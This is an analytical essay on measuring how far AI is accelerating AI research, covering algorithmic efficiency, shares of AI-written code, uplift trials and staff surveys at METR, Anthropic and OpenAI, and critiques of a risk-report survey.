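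In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea with public data and methods from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of each year's data and each year's model design, using up to 10^19 operations, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

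This supports Millidge for small models, but the balance could differ for large ones. Patel and Han note that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they can absorb less. Many design improvements also matter mainly because they make large training runs possible, a benefit that small-scale efficiency comparisons don't measure.

Part of the gain may come from using data better rather than improving its quality. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), reports that efficiency grew about 1.6-fold a year in a contest to train small models quickly on fixed data. Including changes in data raises this to about 2.2-fold. But GPT-2's developers probably trained it on the same text many times, and Gundlach suspects that a larger dataset of similar quality would have helped a great deal. Gundlach roughly estimates that data quality alone accounts for only a two-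 to fourfold gain over the period.

If data drives progress, the feedback could be stronger or weaker than the Jones law suggests. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find many improvements to training data by testing, for instance by training small models on different selections of text, which would strengthen the feedback. But the feedback would be weaker if a company improved its models by paying more experts to write training examples, because that adds an outside input, much like hiring more researchers.

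Training on another model's output can also hide compute. DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, kept 97 per cent of the performance of the larger model whose output it was trained on, with 3 per cent of the training compute. But its developers needed the larger model first. A company that counts only the final training run can report a large efficiency gain that depended on someone else's compute.

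### When the doubling time gets shorter

A shortening doubling time shows that efficiency is growing faster, provided the measurements are comparable. Detecting this early is difficult. In simulations, Ho, Denain and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of capability growth within two or three months. But their method also gave a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations with no acceleration, so they recommend it only as a first warning.

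When applied to real models, the method found that capability growth nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that its index has grown 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. People could have developed reasoning models without help from AI, so the acceleration is not evidence of feedback.

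A drop in the doubling time may also be temporary. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth up to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If the whole gain had arrived in one year, on top of sixfold growth in efficiency from other sources, the doubling time would have fallen from 4.6 months to 2. It would have returned to 4.6 months the next year if the sixfold growth had continued.

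A more recent acceleration is harder to interpret. In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on code from its own codebase, measured before post-training. Lower log-perplexity means better predictions. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

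That is a sevenfold increase in pace, but efficiency may not be growing seven times as fast. Larger training runs also improve predictions, so calculating efficiency growth requires knowing how much compute was used to train each model. Training data that better matches the test code would also improve predictions. Kaplan notes that such measures generally leave out reinforcement learning, which has become an important source of progress.

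### What the doubling time leaves out

Even a perfect measurement of efficiency would be compatible with very different reproduction factors. Suppose a company's efficiency growth accelerates over a year from sixfold to tenfold per year, so the doubling time falls from 4.6 to 3.6 months. Efficiency rises about 7.7-fold over that year. If λ and β are both 0.5, so that the return to research effort is 1, the Jones law implies that research effort grew about 13-fold, and that growth could have come from several sources.

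| Growth in effort from outside inputs | Growth in effort from better algorithms | Reproduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | none | 0 |
| 4-fold | 3.2-fold | 0.57 |
| none | 13-fold | 1.25 |

Total effort here is the outside contribution multiplied by the algorithmic one. In the second row, for example, a 7.7-fold rise in efficiency raised effort 3.2-fold. The elasticity is therefore ln 3.2 ÷ ln 7.7, or about 0.57, and multiplying it by a return of 1 gives the factor. All three companies would report the same doubling times, but only the one in the last row would keep accelerating if its staff and computing power stopped growing.

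To tell these cases apart, researchers have to hold the outside inputs fixed or subtract their effect. These inputs include human researchers, chips for experiments and for running AI researchers, and purchased data. Larger training runs can both inflate measured efficiency and produce better AI researchers, so some of the growth in AI's contribution to research may come from extra chips instead of better algorithms. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that growth in research compute may explain much of the speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic.

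The published data are not yet good enough for this. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns, along with how the companies divide their research spending between people, data and compute. Knowing the efficiency growth alone would give a more accurate doubling time, but the calculation in the table also requires the division of spending.

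## What do the shares of code and experiments done by models tell us?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. These could help where efficiency data fall short, because they concern AI's own contribution to research effort. Most of Anthropic's figures come from Favaro and Clark's *When AI builds itself*. The last row of the table is one of the indicators Anthropic proposed in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

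| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged lines of code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | More than 80 per cent (May 2026) |
| Lines merged per engineer per day, relative to 2021–2024 | 1 | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26 per cent (November 2025) | 76 per cent (May 2026) |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | About 3-fold (May 2025) | About 52-fold (April 2026) |
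| How often Claude's next research step beat the researcher's | 51 per cent (November 2025) | 64 per cent (April 2026) |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude leads | Below 1 per cent (February 2026) | 26 per cent (August 2026) |

### What counts as AI-written code

The 80 per cent figure covers only code that goes into production. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is also conservative because the company can't trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than people.

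OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given a similar figure of about 80 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*. Brockman also said that in December 2025 models went from being able to do about 20 per cent of typical engineering tasks to about 80 per cent. The share of tasks that models can do is different from the share of code they write. Engineers may still do some of those tasks themselves, and the tasks that models can't do may take up most of the working day.

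AI's share of the code overstates its contribution when a team uses AI to write code it would otherwise have skipped. Suppose a team still writes 100 lines by hand and has AI write another 900 for tools it could have managed without. AI's share is 90 per cent, but the original work takes as long as before. For this reason, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code.

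Some of the extra code is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done the work, so the company did not save four years of labor.

### Why a share is not a speed-up

Models can do a large share of the coding while research speeds up only a little, because the other work still takes as long as before (Amdahl's law). If coding takes 30 per cent of a project's time and AI cuts that by 90 per cent, coding still takes 3 per cent of the original time and other work takes 70 per cent. The project takes 73 per cent as long as before, so it goes 1 ÷ 0.73 = 1.37 times as fast.

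The time saved also depends on how long people spend directing and checking the AI. The next table again assumes that coding took 30 per cent of the time before AI.

| Share of code written by AI | Human time per AI-written line, relative to writing it by hand | Speed of the whole project |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 50 per cent | 1.14 |
| 80 per cent | 10 per cent | 1.28 |
| 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 1.00 |
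| 100 per cent | 50 per cent | 1.18 |
| 100 per cent | 10 per cent | 1.37 |

A company where AI writes all the code can gain less from AI than one where it writes 80 per cent, if staff at the first company need longer to check each line.

The reproduction factor depends on how much the next improvement in AI will add, which may be very little once the share is high. In the example with a speed-up of 1.37, coding now takes only 4 per cent of the project's time. A better model that halved the coding time would make the project 2 per cent faster.

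Favaro and Clark argue that Anthropic's evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never develops good research judgement, because people would do only the few per cent of the work that sets the direction. The share of work done by models doesn't support this by itself, because the work left to people would eventually limit the speed of research unless that work kept shrinking.

### What does eight times as much code imply?

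Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of code, but when AI makes code easier to write, researchers may use more of it to replace other work, for instance by building a tool that analyses results for them. In an analysis for METR, Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output to estimate researcher *uplift*, the factor by which AI increases the amount of work a researcher gets done.

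The simplest version treats research output as a product of code and other work, each raised to the power of its share of working time before AI. If AI doesn't help with the other work,

uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of time spent coding)

With half the time spent on coding, uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work. Let *s* be the elasticity of substitution between them, *b* the share of time spent coding before AI, and *g* the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding. If researchers divide their time as well as possible,

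uplift = (b × g^(s − 1) + 1 − b)^(1 ÷ (s − 1))

growth in code output = g^s ÷ uplift^(s − 1)

Since code output grew eightfold, each value of *s* determines both *g* and the uplift.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5 per cent | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17 per cent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50 per cent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83 per cent | 2.91 |
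| 3 | 4.2 | 95 per cent | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so an eightfold rise in code output requires an enormous speed-up, which frees many hours for other work. If it is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, and a smaller speed-up is enough. It is partly a coincidence that the effects offset each other so closely here, since they cancel almost exactly when output grows about 7.4-fold (*e* squared), which is close to eightfold.

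The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa chose 50 per cent because it was roughly the median of what people found reasonable. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.87 at 30 per cent and 4.29 at 70 per cent.

Kwa also considered the possibility that AI speeds up careful, high-stakes code much less than routine code. If the speed-up for high-stakes code is only the cube root of the speed-up for routine code, uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66.

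A more basic problem is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, which lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the recent growth. AI already wrote most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times its old level. Output per person then rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that.

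The extra code may also be worth little. Kwa's colleagues at METR have AI write things they would never write by hand, such as a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other. The formulas account for this only if researchers divide their time in the way that most helps research. In that case, an eightfold rise in code shows that code can replace other work fairly well. But the amount of code would also rise if researchers generated it because doing so had become easy and fun. If AI-written code were 1.5 times as long as necessary and half of what remained after trimming were nearly worthless, useful code would have grown only 2.7-fold, and uplift would be about 1.6.

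Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the conclusion. The estimate leaves out AI's help with tasks other than coding. If AI made work on those tasks 1.3 times as productive, the simple formula would give 3.22 instead of 2.83.

Even a correct estimate of productivity uplift would overstate how much faster research gets, because research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research is proportional to researcher productivity to the power 0.55. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a higher guess of about 5 for doubling the pace, and criticises a statement by Anthropic that implies roughly 40. So Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI had fallen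 "well short" of doubling its pace of progress is compatible with Kwa's estimate.

### Experiments

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Claude has reached a 52-fold speed-up, but that figure depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Comparing the models' results is more useful, and shows rapid improvement at experiments with a fixed goal and a clear score.

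Claude has also designed its own experiments. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents studied how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap they closed between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases.

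OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in counts going back to January 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew significantly over the same period, so researchers could probably have run more experiments even without AI. The count also weights trivial and decisive experiments equally.

The two companies define success differently. Anthropic has a Claude model judge whether a coding session clearly achieved its goal without corrections from the user. OpenAI's successes include tasks in which people stepped in. More than half of its successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. Both companies' success rates can change when staff give AI different tasks, even if the model stays the same.

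Measured results are more informative than counts of experiments. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports two such results. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's best model, rewrote the low-level code that runs on the company's chips. This and related work cut the cost of serving models by 20 per cent. The model also ran hundreds of experiments on a small "draft" model, which guesses the next few words so that the main model can check them all at once. This made text generation more than 15 per cent more efficient.

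If the two gains are independent, the same money buys about 1.44 times as much AI output (1.15 ÷ 0.8). Some of that output can go into further research, so this completes one cycle of the feedback loop. To work out how much AI contributed, OpenAI would have to estimate what its engineers would have achieved without the model.

### Who chooses what to do next?

People have kept their largest advantage over models in research decisions. To compare the two, Anthropic searched its researchers' sessions with Claude and found 129 moments when someone took a detour before getting back on track. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better.

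Claude Mythos Preview's 64 per cent comes from moments Anthropic picked where the researcher had chosen badly, so it doesn't mean that the model chooses better than Anthropic's researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. At these rates, Claude's suggestions would win more than half the time overall only if more than about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were bad. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence that the models are improving, although with 129 cases each figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

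OpenAI's data on how its researchers use AI also suggest that people still make most of the plans. The company sorted its coding agents' text by research activity, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. The amount of text grew for every activity between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. A plan takes far fewer words than a program, however, so that small share could still include important decisions.

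Anthropic's index of AI-led research covers the widest range of work. Claude leads about a quarter of that work, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 internal records and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. One Claude model investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and another rated how automated it was.

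Epoch AI's rating scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work had reached at least the level at which AI collaborates, but none was fully autonomous.

A modest improvement in the models could have caused the jump from below 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. If many tasks were just below the level at which AI leads, a slightly better model would move them all past it at once. The next improvement might then change the figure very little.

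A comment on Redwood Research's blog also objects to any "fraction of work done by AIs" because AI changes what work a company does. Anthropic's task list comes from a time when staff already relied heavily on Claude, so it includes work they took on because Claude made it easy. Weighting tasks by how much they contribute to progress would solve this, but nobody knows those weights.

### What spending can reveal

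OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) reports that the share of research compute going to internal coding models rose 100-fold in six months. The amount of text that the company's agents processed and produced grew only about 22-fold. Part of the difference may come from larger models, which need more compute per word, and the two figures may also cover different groups of staff.

A 100-fold rise could take the share from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent or from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent, and these would affect the feedback very differently. OpenAI cautions that such figures do not measure research progress on their own. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the same day, placed the model below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. METR judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

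By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. Before June, people had worked more hours than agents. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's use of agents would have cost more than $600 a day, and use by each of the heaviest tenth of users would have cost more than $7,000. Willison (2026) noted that the median had been close to zero in February and rose steeply in late July, and guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

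Agent hours can't be added to human hours, because an agent may do a person's week of work in an hour or spend the hour on a dead end. Spending is more closely related to the reproduction factor. If a research budget is divided well, AI labour's share of it equals the elasticity of research effort to AI labour, which is roughly the percentage by which research effort grows when AI labour grows by 1%.

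Suppose that AI labour accounts for 10 per cent of the budget and that a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency lets the company run 1 per cent more AI researchers. Acceleration would then sustain itself only if the return to research effort, *r*, were above 10. If the same gain also made the researchers better, so that effective AI labour rose by 3 per cent, an *r* above 3.3 would be enough. If AI labour accounted for half the budget, the two thresholds would be 2 and 0.67.

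The share of spending is therefore the closest of these shares to the reproduction factor, although it supplies only one part of the calculation. It is also hard to interpret at the moment, because a share that grows 100-fold in six months suggests that companies are still finding out how much AI labour is worth buying. The way they currently divide their budgets may be far from the best.

The share of decisions made by models shows better than the other measures whether human judgement will remain a bottleneck, but the only published test uses selected cases. The number of experiments depends too much on the supply of chips, and the share of code depends too much on how easy code has become to produce.

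Changes over time are more useful than any single share. Anthropic's code output rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level in half a year, which by Kwa's formula increased researcher uplift by a factor of 1.79. By Greenblatt's rule, that amounts to 38 per cent more research effort. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold a year, it rose 2.45-fold over the same half-year, so each 1 per cent increase in efficiency came with about 0.36 per cent more research effort. At that rate, the feedback would sustain itself only if *r* were at least 2.8, and Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models is 1.89. The 0.36 is probably too high if much of the extra code is of little use, or if part of the gain came from larger training runs and more spending on agents. It is too low if AI also helps with work other than coding.

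Even a share of 100 per cent would not show that AI research had become self-sustaining. A company whose AI did all the research would report 100 per cent whether each new model was twice as productive as the last or no better. Even if the models kept improving as researchers, progress could slow as discoveries got harder.

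## How much faster do researchers work with AI?

Timing people as they work with and without AI, or asking them how much it helps, is a more direct way to measure its effect on researchers than counting code. Results range from a 19 per cent slowdown to a 13-fold speed-up, partly because AI has improved and partly because the studies measure different things. Someone who finishes a task four times as fast doesn't necessarily produce four times as much value, and the effect on AI progress is smaller still.

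### From a faster task to faster progress

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with AI and four hours in meetings. AI makes the coding four times as fast and doesn't help with the meetings. Without AI, the same day's work would take 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of 8, so the researcher seems to be 2.5 times as productive.

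This may still exaggerate the gain, because the researcher might now write code that would not have been worth writing by hand. In a note on how AI changes which tasks people choose, METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift. The figures below assume that the researcher also spent half of each day coding before AI.

- *Uplift on old tasks* is how much faster AI makes the work that people did before they had it. Here the old day's work would take 1 + 4 = 5 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.6.
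- *Uplift on new tasks* is how much longer people's current work would take without AI, which is 2.5 here.
- *Uplift in value* is how much more people's work is worth once they have rearranged their time around AI. If the value of a day is the square root of coding times meetings, four times as much code with the same meetings is worth twice as much, so the uplift is 2.

If people divide their time in the most valuable way, uplift in value lies between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks. Uplift on old tasks is too low because it ignores the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. Uplift on new tasks is too high because it counts all the hours the new work would have taken by hand, even if nobody would have spent them.

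The overstatement has no upper limit. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. Suppose a researcher spends one hour of a 40-hour week having AI build a chart display that would have taken 40 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 79 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is almost 2, even if AI doesn't help with anything else and the display is nearly worthless. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) report in *Formal Uplift* that one of them began building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. Each app saved months of effort, but he had built almost none before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

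Two more steps lead from the value of researchers' work to AI progress. By Greenblatt's rule, the pace of research rises only with productivity to the power 0.55. Redwood Research also assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, which more productive researchers do not speed up. For the researcher in the example, the whole chain looks like this:

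| Quantity | Factor |
|---|---|
| Speed on coding tasks | 4 |
| Uplift on new tasks | 2.5 |
| Uplift in value | 2 |
| Pace of algorithmic research with the same chips | 1.46 |
| Pace of AI progress | 1.31 |

If better algorithms account for more than two-thirds of progress, as Kaplan's account of Anthropic suggests, the last figure would be closer to 1.46.

### Timing people with and without AI

The best-known measurement dates from early 2025, when AI tools were much weaker. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 developers, who worked on large, mature software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks,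 a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developers could use AI. Because they had defined the tasks beforehand, writing longer code or splitting work into more tasks could not count as a gain.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed that it had cut the time by 20 per cent. In terms of speed, they had worked at 0.84 times their pace without AI and thought they had worked at 1.25 times. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a saving of 39 per cent and machine learning experts 38 per cent.

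The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because it applied to people who knew their code extremely well and used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, often in an editor that was new to them. But it still matters that experienced people misjudged even the direction of the effect. The size of their error may depend on the tools and the work, so it can't be used to correct later surveys.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time tasks took by an estimated 18 per cent for the returning developers (with an interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more) and 4 per cent for the new ones (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and both intervals include zero.

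METR considers these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts three of them to 12 minutes but doesn't help with the rest. AI reduces the total from 20 hours to 14.6, a saving of 27 per cent. But if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no saving.

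After the coin flip, some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make work without AI look faster than it was. Developers also found it hard to report their hours when they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models materially speed up developers, and that the true effect was probably larger than it appears in the raw data.

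Studying records of ordinary work does not require anyone to give up AI. For the transcript analysis, METR collected 5,305 coding sessions that seven of its technical staff had with Claude in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each result, and METR compared this with the time the person had actively spent. The savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The person with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average, which METR's trials were not designed to measure.

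METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on uplift, for good reason. The language model usually estimated more hours than people did. In a sample of eight pieces of one person's work, three and a half would not have been done without AI, and these made up about 47 per cent of the estimated hours. The sessions also left out any work the staff did without AI.

### Asking people

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The survey included one question about speed and three meant to measure value in different ways. For example, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

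The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the question. This fits the expectation that people use AI for many tasks that are quick but not very valuable. For one of the value questions, respondents also estimated their uplift a year earlier and a year later. The medians were 1.3 for March 2025, 2 for March 2026 and 2.5 for March 2027.

The figure for March 2025 falls in the middle of METR's first trial, which measured a slowdown. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the comparison gives some reason to suspect that people overestimate their gains. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who benefit most from AI may have been more likely to answer. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the lowest gains of any group. METR also examined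 seven people who had given answers of 10 or more to at least two value questions. It could check the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a larger figure in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. Technical staff estimated how many times more productive they were with the model than with no AI. Their answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4.

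The figure came from an informal poll of 130 people on the company's Slack. They estimated how much more they had produced in the past week than they would have without AI, choosing from eight answers between 1 (no gain) and 20 or more, with nothing between 3 and 5. A mean of 4 could therefore come from very different sets of answers. For example, the geometric mean would also have been about 4 if 100 people had answered 3 and 30 had answered 10.

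The question's example referred to core projects that staff would have done with or without AI, which should exclude Cadillac tasks. But participants volunteered and gave quick estimates, and many had changed the kind of work they did since they last worked without AI. Anthropic was very uncertain about the number.

Anthropic estimated that AI progress was less than twice as fast, not four times as fast. In the first weeks of using the model, some staff credited it with major research contributions. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

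Earlier estimates from the company also disagree. Commenters on Redwood Research's post cite a survey of 16 Anthropic staff about the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. The staff estimated productivity gains of 30 to 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent, an uplift of 2. Under Greenblatt's rule, that median implies that research was 46 per cent faster. In a podcast released in February 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 per cent, up from perhaps 5 per cent six months earlier. If he meant the pace of research, the same rule converts his estimate to an uplift of about 1.3 to 1.4.

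### What a true fourfold gain would imply

Redwood Research doubts that Anthropic's staff were four times as productive with AI. The claim could mean what Redwood calls a fourfold "serial labor acceleration", in which Anthropic would benefit as much from its current AI as from having no AI but employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. This is worth much more than a workforce four times as large, because a larger workforce can duplicate work and still has to wait for one step to finish before starting the next.

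If researchers truly worked four times as fast, algorithmic research would be about 2.1 times as fast (4 to the power 0.55). With algorithms responsible for two-thirds of progress, AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI as a "dramatic acceleration", so the company would already have been close to that threshold.

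The exponent of 0.55 is a guess, and Redwood Research also considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. These give quite different answers.

| Exponent | Pace of AI progress with a fourfold acceleration | Acceleration needed to double AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 21-fold |
| 0.55 | 1.76 | 5.3-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.09 | 3.7-fold |

A fourfold acceleration would have crossed the threshold with the highest exponent. Anthropic estimates that a doubling would take roughly a 40-fold acceleration, which would require an exponent of only about 0.25.

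Redwood Research guessed that Mythos Preview accelerated work by a factor of about 1.55, which would make AI progress roughly 18 per cent faster. It based this guess on conversations with Anthropic employees and experience with AI models, so, like the poll, the figure is not a measurement. If Redwood Research became convinced of the fourfold figure, its median forecast for AI that can take over coding would fall from four years away to about 1.3 years, mostly because it would have learned that AI was already more capable than it had thought.

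This argument makes the figure hard to use as reassurance, though it doesn't prove that the staff were wrong. If staff were four times as productive, Anthropic was much closer to a doubling of progress than it reported. If the poll measured something weaker, such as speed on the tasks where AI helps most, it is poor evidence about the pace of research.

### The survey behind a safety judgement

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development. Automated tests could no longer settle this, because recent models passed most of them. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

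METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) criticised how Anthropic had conducted and interpreted the survey. The lowest answer was "unlikely", which covered any probability below 50 per cent. Every respondent could therefore have put the chance at 40 per cent and still appeared to support the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting people enter any number.

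The wording may also have influenced the answers. Respondents read that the survey was a main input for "ruling out" a higher risk level, and the questions were about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Five people at first gave answers other than "unlikely", and Anthropic asked them what they had meant. It did not follow up with people whose answers implied low risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it had only summaries of them.

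Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any risky field of research.

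METR also objected that the survey asked about the wrong threshold, because progress could speed up enormously while people still set the direction of research. Asking whether a model can replace someone is therefore no substitute for measuring uplift.

### Comparing better and worse assistants

Comparing researchers' productivity with and without AI isn't enough to calculate the reproduction factor, because the factor depends on how much the uplift from AI rises when AI improves. Suppose two companies both find that AI makes their researchers three times as productive, and both have just doubled their algorithmic efficiency without adding people or chips.

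| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift with the previous model | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Uplift with the current model | 3 | 3 |
| Rise in productivity per 1 per cent of efficiency | 0.10 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Rise in research effort per 1 per cent of efficiency | 0.055 per cent | 0.55 per cent |
| Return to research effort (*r*) needed for self-sustaining acceleration | 18 | 1.8 |

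The fourth row multiplies the third by Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. AI helps both companies equally today, but only the second company's feedback could plausibly sustain itself.

A better trial would therefore randomly assign people a current model, one from six months earlier or one from a year earlier. This could also reduce the selection problem, since developers who refuse to work without AI might accept a slightly older model. Everyone would need the same budget for running agents, or the results would mix the effects of better models and higher spending. Participants should also be free to run several agents at once.

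*We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes something close to this design: timing people on a fixed set of tasks each time a new model comes out, and comparing the results with estimates of how long the tasks would take by hand. With 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI, this would cost around $10,000 per model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in AI research. An error in the estimates for work by hand would not affect the comparison between two models, because the tasks are the same for both. Different engineers would have to do the tasks each time, since people work faster on a problem they have already solved.

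But the differences between models may be small. Redwood Research guesses that serial labor acceleration was about 1.3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.55 with Mythos Preview. If tasks sped up in the same proportion, they would take 16 per cent less time with the newer model. In METR's second trial, the estimate for new developers had a margin of about 12 percentage points either way, so a trial of that size would only just detect such a difference.

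In the meantime, surveys roughly indicate the slope. In METR's survey, the median value uplift rose from 1.3 to 2 in a year, and by Greenblatt's rule, that increase makes research about 27 per cent faster. If algorithmic efficiency grew sixfold over that year, each 1 per cent gain in efficiency came with about 0.13 per cent more research effort. The feedback would then sustain itself only if *r* were at least 7.6. But most respondents did not work at leading AI companies, and they estimated the 2025 figure from memory. Part of the rise may also have come from practice with the tools or heavier use.

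METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed and survey managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more accurately than the people using the tools. Repeating the same questions for each new model would show changes between models more clearly than comparing differently worded polls. Trials on single tasks would still miss delays such as long waits for review or for chips. To measure those delays, a company would have to give whole teams different models for several months and compare how far their research advanced.

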